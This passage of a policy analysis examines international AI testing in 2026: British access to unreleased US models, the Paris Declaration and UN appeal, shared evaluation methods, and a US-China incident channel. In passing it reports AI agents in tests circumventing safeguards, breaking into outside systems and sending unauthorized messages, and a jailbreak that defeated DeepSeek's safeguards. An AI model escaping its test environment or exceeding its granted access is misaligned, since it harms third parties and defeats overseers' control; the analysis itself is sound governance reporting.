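On October 11, the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had changed its mind after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister. According to Butcher's summary, AISI would again receive unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Politico had not named Google DeepMind in September, so either the original request was broader than Politico reported or the Telegraph was describing AISI's access in general.

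Narayan confirmed the news the next day. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reports that Narayan was "very confident" AISI would be able to test the latest models. He partly credited a recent AI summit involving King Charles, which had brought ministers and technology executives together. When Bloomberg asked whether the arrangement would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

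His caution was reasonable. Neither Butcher nor Stan reports whether American agencies would still go first, how many days AISI would get, or whether it would receive models with their filters off. In 1946 Britain lost access to American nuclear work through an act of Congress, which took years to change. The September request was much easier to withdraw, but a White House office could just as easily make another.

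The two governments still disagreed about regulation more broadly. Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister since the June dispute, had recently promised to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek common safety standards. Trump preferred to let American developers largely regulate themselves. His decision to restore access anyway suggests that the United States can accept British testing without accepting British ideas about regulation. Britain may therefore have to keep testing and regulation separate to retain its access.

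In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, the speech that accompanied the announcement, Narayan (2026) recalled that Parliament's early laws on child labor achieved little until Britain appointed its first four factory inspectors in 1833. The comparison is awkward for AISI because those inspectors had a legal right to enter the mills, whereas AISI needs an invitation from companies in another country. Narayan promised to legislate "wherever necessary", but Parliament cannot order the White House to let a model leave the United States.

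Outsiders cannot easily check whether access has held for models released since October. The British government does not usually confirm which models AISI is testing. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reproduces a question from January about whether AISI had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta, as it had received Google DeepMind's Gemini 3. Narayan replied that the government gave no "running commentary" on the models being tested. The October announcements promised access, but they do not show that AISI later got the models in time to test them properly. A statement by AISI or a developer would be better evidence if it named a later model, the date AISI received it and the state of its filters.

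### Can other governments rely on American results?

If American agencies test a model first, other governments have to decide how much to trust the results, especially when they can't test the model themselves. CAISSI, the center that would produce many of those results, was in a weak position by the autumn. Its staff reported informally to the White House, according to two former government officials cited in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. Both spoke anonymously to protect current employees, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the center.

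The center also lacked a permanent leader. Its director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and his successor resigned after a few months. The head of NIST, its parent institute, was also running the center. The Associated Press put the center's annual budget at $10 million, while Sexton cites $15 million. The AP figure is about one-eighth of the budget of AISI, which lists £66 million in annual funding and more than 100 technical staff.

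The center had stopped publishing its reports on how safely models performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Gizmodo had already reported doubts in June about the center's freedom to publish, at a time when officials expected it to keep testing models and sharing its work inside the government. An ally with good intelligence links might still see the results, but most other countries would have to rely on the American government's account of them.

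The planned transfer of three senior CAISSI officials to the White House creates a more specific conflict. Reuters reports that they would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Cairncross's office asked developers to withhold models from AISI. He would therefore help supervise the American tests while his office influenced whether anyone abroad could check them.

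Critics quoted by the Associated Press worry that officials could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry, though nobody has shown that this has happened. Supporters of the change think being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and perhaps more money. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department prompted the move. Foreign institutes might benefit, since an objection from another office would be less likely to undo a promise from a center with White House backing.

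AISI is also exposed to politics, since it is part of the British government and its minister attends cabinet. But a week after discovering its own failure, it published an embarrassing account that included the number of runs, the settings and the mistakes, so outsiders could judge how much weight to give the findings. When CAISSI publishes nothing about a model, a foreign government can't tell whether the model passed, whether the center tested for the danger at all, or whether officials decided to keep a bad result private.

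European aviation regulators could examine the 737 MAX themselves once they stopped trusting the American regulator's judgment. But AISI can repeat an American test only if it has access to the model, so Britain needs that access most when it doubts American results.

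## Joint declarations and common testing methods

Britain regained access to American models by lobbying the White House, but few other governments had much hope of succeeding that way. Many of them tried acting together instead. Within seven weeks in the autumn of 2026, groups of governments signed two legally non-binding declarations on frontier AI. Government testers had already spent about two years comparing how they examine models, and most of the cooperation under way by December came from that earlier work.

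### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, organized the September appeal and launched it as world leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly. The leaders referred directly to the summer's break-ins, writing that AI systems had recently been "circumventing testing safeguards, exploiting vulnerabilities and gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems", but they named no company.

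The incidents were only part of their motive. The leaders also cited scientists and executives who feared that development would outrun anyone's ability to manage the risks. Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026) reports that Støre was in close contact with foreign colleagues the week before the launch. Evan Hubinger, who leads a research team at Anthropic, had just warned publicly about the speed of progress. Støre said that if three heads of arms companies had announced they were losing control of their products, his government would have stepped in. The break-ins made such warnings easier to believe, so the effects of the two are hard to separate.

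The leaders made three requests, each to a different group:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation by qualified people with enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organizations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
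- UN member states should "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross certain levels of capability.

The word "mandatory" appears only in the request to companies. But it takes a government to make testing mandatory in any useful sense, and the leaders did not promise to pass a law requiring it. Their request for shared incident reports is clearer, but they set no deadline and did not say who should receive the reports.

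News reports gave different numbers of signatories. President of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026) gives the official launch figure of 22 leaders from 20 countries. The number of leaders is higher because Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and so did Ursula von der Leyen for the European Commission. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day later, and the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns for limits on AI, wrote of 22. The list that the President of the Republic of Finland published contains these countries:

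- **Europe:** Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Türkiye
- **Elsewhere:** Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates

France did not sign the appeal, and neither did China, India, Japan, South Korea, Britain or the United States, although it stayed open for other leaders to join. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* cautions that a missing signature does not prove opposition to the idea. This applies to France, whose foreign minister argued for international rules at the United Nations two days later.

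Only five of the ten members of NAAIMES, the international testing network, signed at the launch: Australia, Canada, the European Union, Kenya and Singapore. The American center and AISI, two of the network's most experienced testers, belong to governments that did not sign then.

### The Security Council meeting of September 23

France used its September presidency of the Security Council to call a meeting on AI and international security. Foreign Minister Jean-Noël Barrot chaired it and compared the moment to the start of the atomic age, when governments also had to regulate a new technology.

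The outside speakers made more specific proposals about incidents than most of the diplomats. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report one. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted rapid systems for reporting and classifying incidents, with secure channels for governments, critical infrastructure operators and technical experts to warn one another. Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted systems that would let states check what a model can do.

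These proposals would have helped with problems from the summer. Without a common definition, for example, California officials could decide that the Hugging Face break-in was below their reporting threshold while European officials opened an investigation into it. But Altman and Amodei were asking governments to set up channels for warnings that their companies could already send, yet OpenAI had taken a month to tell Australia that an agent had breached the country's Medicare portal.

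The American representative, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios, opposed both a pause in development and any "new global governance structure". He told allies that the United States wanted them to share in AI's benefits. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026), an Associated Press story, also quotes China's ambassador, Fu Cong, who warned against countries "banding together" in technology cliques and forcing others to take sides. He accused unnamed powers of seeking "digital hegemony" and promoted open-source models, which any country can download and run.

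Both governments were offering access to AI in different forms, but neither offered foreign governments a role in testing it. Kratsios's offer to allies covered the benefits of the technology, and Politico reported the next day that the White House wanted new models withheld from British testers. The Chinese approach is more useful to foreign testers in one respect, because an institute can examine a downloadable model without anyone's permission, though it usually gets the model only when everyone else does.

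Russia also resisted international control. *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026) reports that Russia's deputy ambassador wanted each state to decide on its own controls, and any international dialogue to be between governments and based on consensus. The United States, China and Russia can each veto a Council resolution, so a binding decision on AI testing was very unlikely, whatever Britain and France wanted.

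### What the Paris signatories promised

On November 9, President Emmanuel Macron gathered about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, many of them by video. The Dutch government's version of the resulting document calls it the Paris Declaration, while the French presidency's version calls it the Paris Call (Élysée, *Paris Call for AI safety and security*, 2026). The signatories said they were building on earlier efforts, including the September appeal and the Security Council meeting.

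The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) lists nine governments and nine companies. The governments are Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. The companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. An early news report, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), listed six countries and ten companies, the tenth being the Japanese developer Sakana AI.

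The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions. Of the four developers that had disclosed that their models broke into outside systems during tests, only OpenAI and Anthropic joined. Germany and the European Commission, which had both supported the September appeal, are also missing from the Dutch list. The Commission is the only authority that can already demand information from developers by law.

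Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway signed both texts. Britain, France and Japan signed only the Paris text. One possible reason is that it is less demanding, since it does not propose a new international institution. France may also have preferred to sign its own initiative.

Macron said afterwards that he had obtained commitments from everyone on independent evaluation, incident alerts and developers' responsibility. Some of those commitments are worded much more strongly than others.

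| Pledge | Who made it | Words that limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Set up a common framework for evaluating models and managing their risks | Policymakers, researchers and developers | "building on existing frameworks" |
| Publish evaluation findings in a standard format and create a public repository | All signatories | "non-sensitive"; the contents "could encompass" test protocols and results |
| Support testing by independent evaluators | Developers | "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
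| Build ways to shut models down, including during training and internal use | Developers | "within their control" |
| Share timely information about serious incidents | Policymakers, researchers and developers | "recognize the value of"; "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help" |
| Offer confidential channels for whistleblowers | Policymakers | "on reasonable grounds" |

The first commitment, the common framework, would cover loss of control over a model and dangerous misuse, especially hacking and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It would include shared technical standards and testing tools. The signatories recognized that NAAIMES could help make results easier to compare and more accessible to countries in different regions, but they did not give the network a budget or any right to receive models.

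The repository is the easiest of these promises to check, because outsiders will be able to see whether it exists and what is in it. The signatories agreed to publish findings, which is firmer than recognizing that publication would be useful. What gets published will depend largely on who decides that a finding is sensitive. A developer could call an embarrassing result sensitive, and a security agency could say the same of almost anything about hacking. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* sets out the Canadian institute's idea of selective disclosure, under which an evaluator could withhold the attack itself and still publish the number of attempts, the settings and the success rate.

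Under the second commitment, on responsibility, signatories promised to comply strictly with safety standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognize, so each government can choose its own standards. Developers also promised to support outside evaluators, but only in ways "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". In the United States, those arrangements include government review before foreign partners see a model, so Anthropic could withhold its next Mythos model from AISI and still argue that it had kept its promise.

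The shutdown pledge is stronger because it covers training and internal use, which many reporting laws leave out. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, began in an internal test. But a developer that has published a model's weights cannot shut down other people's copies. The signatories acknowledged the risk that people will remove a model's safeguards and stressed the benefits of open models for research, but they did not otherwise address this problem.

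Their third commitment, the most relevant to what happened in the summer, covers serious cyber incidents, loss of control over an AI system, and "material precursor signals of serious harm". The last category could include the unauthorized messages that an OpenAI team noticed in May, which California's reporting law did not clearly cover. The signatories also envisaged governments sharing reports with each other.

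Signatories took on only a weak duty despite this wide scope. They called rapid alert systems essential but agreed only to recognize the value of better reporting and to explore whether a new mechanism would help. By contrast, the 1986 nuclear convention requires a country that has a covered accident to notify others "forthwith". If an OpenAI agent breached another Australian portal, the company could take a month to report it without clearly breaking its promise. Australia did not sign, so it could not complain as a fellow signatory.

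### Testing methods that predate the incidents

NAAIMES finished its first guidance document in July, the month the Hugging Face break-in became public, but the break-in cannot have prompted it. According to AISI, the members met in San Diego in late 2025 for workshops on good testing practice. They published a list of agreed practices in February 2026, and the July document builds on that list and on earlier American guidance.

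NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is a manual for outside evaluators, particularly new ones. It covers tests in which software gives a model a set of questions or tasks and grades the answers, often using a second language model. An evaluator first writes down the purpose of the test and the exact ability it should measure, then chooses an existing set of questions and checks it for two common faults. The leading models may all score near the top, so that their scores no longer distinguish them, or a model may have seen the questions during training, which can make its score too high. Evaluators should also compare the automatic grades with human judgments on a representative sample.

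The advice on comparing results matters most for international oversight. Suppose a model solves a hacking task in 30 percent of attempts. An institute that allows one attempt would report a success rate of 30 percent. Another that allows ten independent attempts, and counts the task as solved if any succeeds, would expect a rate of about 97 percent. Both figures are correct, but a minister who saw them side by side might conclude that the second institute had tested a much more dangerous model.

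The network's solution is to keep scoring the same in every test but let prompts and settings differ when the aim is to find the best performance a model can give, since instructions that suit one model may suit another badly. Evaluators should then record each change they made and how it affected the result. With these records, two institutes that run different tests can understand why their results differ.

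The document leaves out much of what the summer's incidents made urgent. It does not cover tests of AI agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, or tests of how likely a model is to misbehave. Members also excluded the interpretation of results, where governments are most likely to disagree. They refer readers to other guides, including one by METR, for the design of isolated test environments. Later the same month, AISI discovered that agents in one of its own tests had used open internet access to act against real people.

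It made sense for members to start with automated tests, because these are usually the first tests a new evaluator runs. UK AISI says the network will give particular attention to agents in its next guidance. The incidents may speed up that guidance, but members were already discussing the difficulties of testing agents when they met in Seoul in July.

Institutes had also tested models together well before 2026. The British and American institutes signed a memorandum in April 2024 and, according to AISI, began joint testing. The network ran separate exercises.

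| Date | Testers | Models | What they measured | What they found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Britain and the United States | An upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, before release | Biology, hacking, software development and safeguards | Publicly known methods got past most of the safeguards tested |
| November 2024 | Network members, led by Britain, Singapore and the United States | Llama 3.1 405B | Academic knowledge, invented answers and use of several languages | Small differences in method changed the results |
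| December 2024 | Britain and the United States | OpenAI's o1, before release | Biology, hacking and software development | o1 solved 45 percent of a public set of hacking problems, against 35 percent for the best earlier model tested |
| February 2025 | Nine network members, without the United States | Two models with public weights | Safeguards in ten languages, with more than 6,000 prompts | Safeguards and automatic graders were less reliable in some languages than in others |
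| July 2025 | The same nine members | Several models working as agents | Data leaks, fraud and hacking | Mainly lessons about how to test agents |

The results are modest. On the 40 hacking problems, o1 solved four more than the earlier model, a gap that chance could explain. A single institute would have struggled to get the results of the language tests, because few institutes have staff who can judge a dangerous answer in both Kiswahili and Telugu. A government whose citizens don't use English has good reason to want those tests repeated on newer models.

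In each of the two British-American tests, the two governments examined the same unreleased model and published their findings together. Anthropic and OpenAI had to agree to the tests, and so, in effect, did Washington. The network's first two exercises used models that anyone could download, so no company or government could stop them. This difference helps explain why work on common methods continued through the disputes of 2026 while early access did not. Using downloadable models also limits what the network can learn, since the most capable models are usually not available for download.

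Other members have written guidance on narrower questions. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models* recommends testing a complete product in the setting where people will use it. This approach suits countries that buy AI rather than build it. A bank in Singapore can test the assistant it plans to install even if its government never sees the underlying model before release. The French institute advises testers with little money to first identify which decision a result would change, then start with a light test and go further only if that test shows something.

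### Britain's partnership with Canada

Britain and Canada renewed a partnership between their AI institutes on October 13, a day after Britain's AI minister confirmed that AISI would get early access again. The partnership also began before the incidents, in May 2024. The UK Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) sets out three areas of work: standards, information and technical cooperation.

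Britain and Canada made their firmest promises about sharing information. They will hold regular exchanges on what frontier models can do, new risks and testing methods. They can share sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. The Paris signatories were still considering a month later whether they needed a new mechanism, whereas Britain and Canada could use secure channels their agencies already had. The usual limits on passing on intelligence would still keep many of these reports from the rest of the testing network.

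The partnership's plans for testing are more tentative, with Britain and Canada only "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. Neither country has a developer that competes with the leading American companies, so a joint test of the strongest models would still need American consent. Working together could nevertheless save effort. If both institutes receive a model two weeks before its release, one could test its hacking capabilities while the other tests its biology capabilities, provided each trusts the other's methods. This would be a small step towards mutual recognition.

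Britain and Norway issued a joint statement of intent on November 12, three days after both had signed the Paris Declaration. The UK Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers AI security and international governance, as well as defense and computing power. Bilateral agreements are quicker to conclude than global ones, but a country with little expertise to offer may struggle to find a partner.

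### Do declarations replace enforcement?

The French AI safety group CeSIA objected that the Paris Declaration has no means of enforcement, and Stanciuc notes that the signatories set no shared limits on risk. They did not agree, for example, that a developer must stop if a model can break out of its test environment. A company can therefore disclose a danger, manage it as it sees fit and still release the model.

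Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, had made a broader criticism in September in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026). He welcomed the calls for coordination but wanted every country to act immediately through its own laws. He asked for licenses before development and before release, liability for companies, criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm, and a halt to the most dangerous work. Companies that failed to meet basic safety requirements would lose access to a country's market.

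Aguirre is right that governments don't need a treaty to do most of this. A country can ban a product on its own territory, as aviation authorities did with the 737 MAX. But the harm from a ban depends on the size of the market and on what can replace the product. Airlines could fly other aircraft while the MAX was grounded. European governments had no equal substitute for the models they lost in June, and many would hesitate to impose the same loss on themselves. A joint ban by many countries would put more pressure on developers, but the governments would have to coordinate it.

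Supporters of voluntary agreements reply that early, weak texts make stronger ones easier to reach later. For technical rules, UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) proposes working out good practice with developers rather than imposing requirements on them. That practice could later inform formal standards. Legislators who want to require safe test environments would then have a tested description to write into law.

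The history of nuclear safety partly supports this argument. Voluntary guidelines made the 1986 notification treaty quick to write, but governments wrote it only after Chernobyl. After Fukushima, they adopted a non-binding declaration instead of a binding amendment. An early agreement can therefore save time once there is political support for a stronger one, or it can give reluctant governments something easier to sign instead.

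Some of the Paris pledges could develop in the first way. With an agreed classification of incidents, a later law could require incidents of one class to be reported within a fixed number of hours. A standard format for test results would make it easier for one authority to accept another's findings. Officials could draft both without American support, but a classification that the United States rejects would be of limited use for incidents at American companies.

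### Britain's plans for the G20

Britain will chair the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027. In his September speech to the UN General Assembly, Prime Minister Andy Burnham promised to put AI at the center of that presidency. Stanciuc reports that he wanted to broker a global agreement. Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband told the Security Council that Britain would seek a single set of global standards for safe AI development.

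The G20 includes both the United States and China, which gives it an advantage over the Paris group but also makes agreement harder. The G20 decides by consensus, and its declarations are not legally binding. Only nine of its 21 members, which include the European Union and the African Union, signed the September appeal at its launch or the Paris Declaration. The United States, China, India and Russia are among the 12 that signed neither. President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI in the same week that Burnham announced his plan.

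A narrower agreement on how to test models has a better chance. The United States remained in NAAIMES through all the disputes of 2026, and AISI still counts the American testing center among its technical partners. Part of that center's job is to secure American dominance of international standards, so Washington has a reason to help write them. AISI's assurance that it does not seek to mandate anything may also make the work easier for American officials to accept. But an agreement on these terms would probably leave each government to decide whether to make the standards mandatory.

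China is not a member of the testing network, so Britain would be asking Chinese officials to endorse methods that other countries had written without them. Fu Cong's warning about technology cliques suggests they might object. Britain could invite Chinese testers to help revise the methods before the summit, but it would need to avoid giving the White House a new reason to withhold models from AISI.

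## What the United States and China can share after an incident

China is not a member of the testing network, but in September 2026 the United States promised to set up a direct channel with China for warnings about AI incidents. Most of the network's members have no such promise. The two governments announced it in the same week that the press reported the White House's request about British testers. The promise and the request are compatible because a government can warn of an accident without revealing how a model works. American and Soviet leaders made a similar distinction during the Cold War.

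### The 1963 hotline and the 1972 naval agreement

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to encode, send and translate. Nikita Khrushchev had Moscow radio broadcast his final letter because the usual route was too slow. That December, American diplomats proposed a direct link between the capitals. FAS's *Hotline* quotes the American view that the governments should generally keep it for emergencies, such as a military crisis moving too fast for normal consultation.

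The two sides signed the *Memorandum of Understanding Between the United States of America and the Union* (1963) on June 20, eight months after the crisis. It made each government responsible for keeping the link on its own territory working continuously and for delivering messages promptly to its head of government. It did not oblige either leader to send anything, and it gave neither side any information about the other's missiles.

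The link, a teleprinter, proved useful in the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying to the ship's aid. Soviet commanders might otherwise have mistaken the flights for an intervention in the war. A further agreement in 1971 came closer to incident reporting by requiring each government to notify the other immediately of an accidental, unauthorized or unexplained event that might involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of nuclear war.

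The American and Soviet navies had a different problem, because their crews kept provoking each other. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days in the Sea of Japan. A year later a Soviet bomber crashed in the Norwegian Sea after flying low past an American aircraft carrier. The United States proposed talks in 1968, the Soviet Union accepted in 1970, and the two countries signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in May 1972.

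Under this agreement, a ship watching the other navy must stay far enough away to avoid endangering it. Crews must not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at passing ships, or shine searchlights at their bridges. Each side announces dangerous exercises in advance, normally three to five days ahead, and reports collisions through its naval attachés. Officers from both sides meet every year to review what went wrong. The agreement does not allow either side to board the other's ships or inspect their weapons.

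The US Navy secretary, John Lehman, said in 1985 that incidents were far less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s. Better relations in the 1970s may explain some of the early decline, but the agreement lasted when relations soured again. The agreement could not prevent deliberate collisions. In February 1988, Soviet warships bumped two American ships in the Black Sea because the governments disagreed about the right to sail through Soviet waters.

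### The US-China channel for AI incidents

American and Chinese officials first met formally to discuss AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. Six months later, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Donald Trump and Xi discussed an official AI dialogue in Beijing in May 2026 but did not formalize it, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). The idea of talks therefore predated the summer's break-ins, as did many of the plans that governments adopted after them.

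On September 20, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident notification system to Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. The officials kept chip export controls out of the talks, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). China's commerce ministry called the meeting the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, Global Times reported in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Using the trade talks allowed both sides to rely on officials who already met regularly, but it also means a tariff dispute could interrupt AI safety discussions.

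Both governments confirmed the plan after Xi's visit to Washington that week. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the two announcements, which are almost identical. The main difference is that the White House promised a channel for "SI incidents" (short for super intelligence, Trump's preferred term), while the Chinese government promised one for "AI incidents". According to Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), the governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces.

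It is unclear how much of the channel exists. A week after the announcement, the headline of Brown (2026), *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*, still called the system a proposal. On November 10, Bessent said the two sides had agreed to establish the channel. He also expected them to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that, as of November 17, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify or what should happen after an alert.

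| | 1963 hotline | 1972 naval agreement | 2026 AI channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the sides exchange | Messages between leaders | Signals, notice of dangerous exercises and reports of collisions | Warnings of serious incidents |
| What triggers it | An emergency, in either leader's judgment | Listed maneuvers, exercises and collisions | Not public |
| Regular meetings | None | Every year | An AI dialogue, with a round promised for November |
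| Inspection | None | None | None announced |

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi asked for coordination on AI safety and for humans to keep control of the technology, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain it, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). A bilateral warning channel is compatible with both positions because it would not restrict what either country builds.

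BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a larger result. The report is weak evidence that the leaders agreed on any rule of conduct, because BigGo is a news aggregator and Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails. A rule like the naval ones might forbid testing a hacking agent with open internet access. It would have applied to AISI's July tests, and both countries could follow it without showing each other their models.

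Scientists have been more specific than the governments. The International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together Chinese and Western researchers since 2023, including Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, they proposed that no AI system should be able to autonomously carry out cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm. In Venice that September, they called on states to require model registration and agree on warning signs that would trigger action. Researchers at Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution have also discussed AI and security since 2019. None of these people can commit a government, but they can work out definitions that officials could use when they need a threshold for the channel.

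### How China presented the American incidents

Chinese state media did not use the summer's break-ins to embarrass the United States when announcing the channel. *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from the state news agency Xinhua, mentioned "AI-related incidents" without naming an American company or a specific case. Foreign Minister Wang Yi said the presidents had agreed to work together to prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI, according to The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026).

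Wang's phrase fits criminals who use AI better than agents that leave their test environment. Xi's November appeal for human control comes closer to what happened at Hugging Face. China may have kept its language general to protect the summits, or because its own developers could have a similar accident. Days before the announcement, its ambassador had complained to the Security Council about technology cliques, so Chinese officials were willing to criticize the United States over access to AI.

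Chinese coverage also played down the practical parts of the dialogue. *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (Shi and Liu, 2026), Xinhua's report on Bessent's November speech, included his remark about guarding against shared risks but left out the exchange on testing and the incident channel. EconoTimes similarly notes that China's public summary of the September agreement did not list testing before release. For now, Bessent's statements are the main evidence that American and Chinese officials may compare test methods.

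### China's own rules on testing and incidents

China does require testing, but mainly for different dangers. Under 2023 rules, a company must pass a security assessment before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. A 2024 technical standard calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of a set of questions that it should not answer. Most of the listed risks concern what a model says, such as banned political content, discrimination or violations of privacy. A model could pass and still be very good at breaking into networks, the danger that most worries American and British testers.

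China's deadlines for reporting incidents are stricter than American ones. Since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure in China have had one hour to report a serious cybersecurity incident, and most other network operators have had four. New York's AI law will allow 72 hours. But the Chinese rules cover damage to networks and data in general, so they would not clearly require a developer to report that its agent had broken into a foreign company. The reports also go only to Chinese authorities.

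Another Chinese rule could obstruct an incident channel. Since 2021, China has required companies to tell the industry ministry about security flaws in their products within two days. It also prohibits anyone from giving an undisclosed flaw to a foreign organization other than the product's maker. Suppose a Chinese developer's AI agent found an unknown flaw in American software, as OpenAI's agents found one in another company's product. The developer could warn the American software maker but not CAISI, the American testing center. The Chinese government could pass on the warning, but it would have to choose between helping a rival repair the flaw and keeping it for its own intelligence agencies. American agencies face the same choice when they find a flaw in software used in China.

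### The October draft export controls

On October 16, China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 40 more technologies. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) lists 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and 5 in biomedicine. The draft would ban exports of 14 of these technologies and restrict exports of the other 26. The bans would cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defense, core government work or critical information infrastructure.

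The exemptions matter most to foreign testers. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the controls would apply when a company deploys a restricted model overseas, but not when foreigners use it through a website, an app or a programming interface. Technology already published in papers or open-source releases would also be exempt, and new open-source exports would get simplified licensing. EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) reports that since the day the draft appeared, companies have had to register some transfers in advance.

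Unlike the Chinese draft, the American order of June covered online use of Anthropic's models. Under the Chinese draft, a tester in London could keep using a Chinese model online but might not be able to get a private copy. Online access is less useful for serious testing, because the operator can see the questions, keep its filters on and change the model between tests.

There is no known link between the draft and the American incidents. *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (Chan, 2026) reports national security concerns about "misuse and abuse", the same words Wang had used in September, but the phrase is too general to show that the break-ins prompted the draft. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) describes the revision as routine management not aimed at any country. Analysts quoted by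 Global Times said that China now exports advanced technology as well as importing it, and has to stop core technology from leaving.

The draft's contents also make a link to the incidents less likely. Seventeen of the 40 entries have nothing to do with AI, and a ministry reacting to rogue agents would have little reason to include solar cells. Rivalry with Washington explains more of the draft, and AsiaOne presents it that way. The incidents could still affect the final version, for example if officials decide that models with strong hacking abilities need tighter limits.

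### What testers can learn from published weights

Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, which lets a foreign government test a model on its own computers without asking permission. In September 2025 the American testing center, then called CAISI, published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, using downloaded copies that it ran on its own servers. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Filters that American companies run alongside their models may explain part of that gap.

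Testers who have a model's weights can control every setting, repeat a task as often as their budget allows, and retrain a copy to see how easily the safeguards can be removed. AISI would need a developer's help to do some of this with a closed American model. Several institutes can also test the same weights and check one another's results directly.

The biggest drawback is still that testers usually get the weights no earlier than anyone else. A good test result is also weak evidence that modified copies are safe, because a criminal can retrain the model for hacking after the institute has finished. And the weights contain no record of what happened in the developer's laboratory, so if an agent had escaped during training, a tester who examined the published model a month later would probably find no trace of the escape.

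Published weights also help American testers more than Chinese ones. Lim and Kok describe China as slightly behind the United States, so American testers can download Chinese models that are not far from the frontier. The strongest American models are closed, and Anthropic and OpenAI do not offer their services in China, so Chinese testers can't buy ordinary access. They can examine only the weaker models that American companies publish. A Chinese official could reasonably ask why China should keep its models open to American inspection when it gets so little in return.

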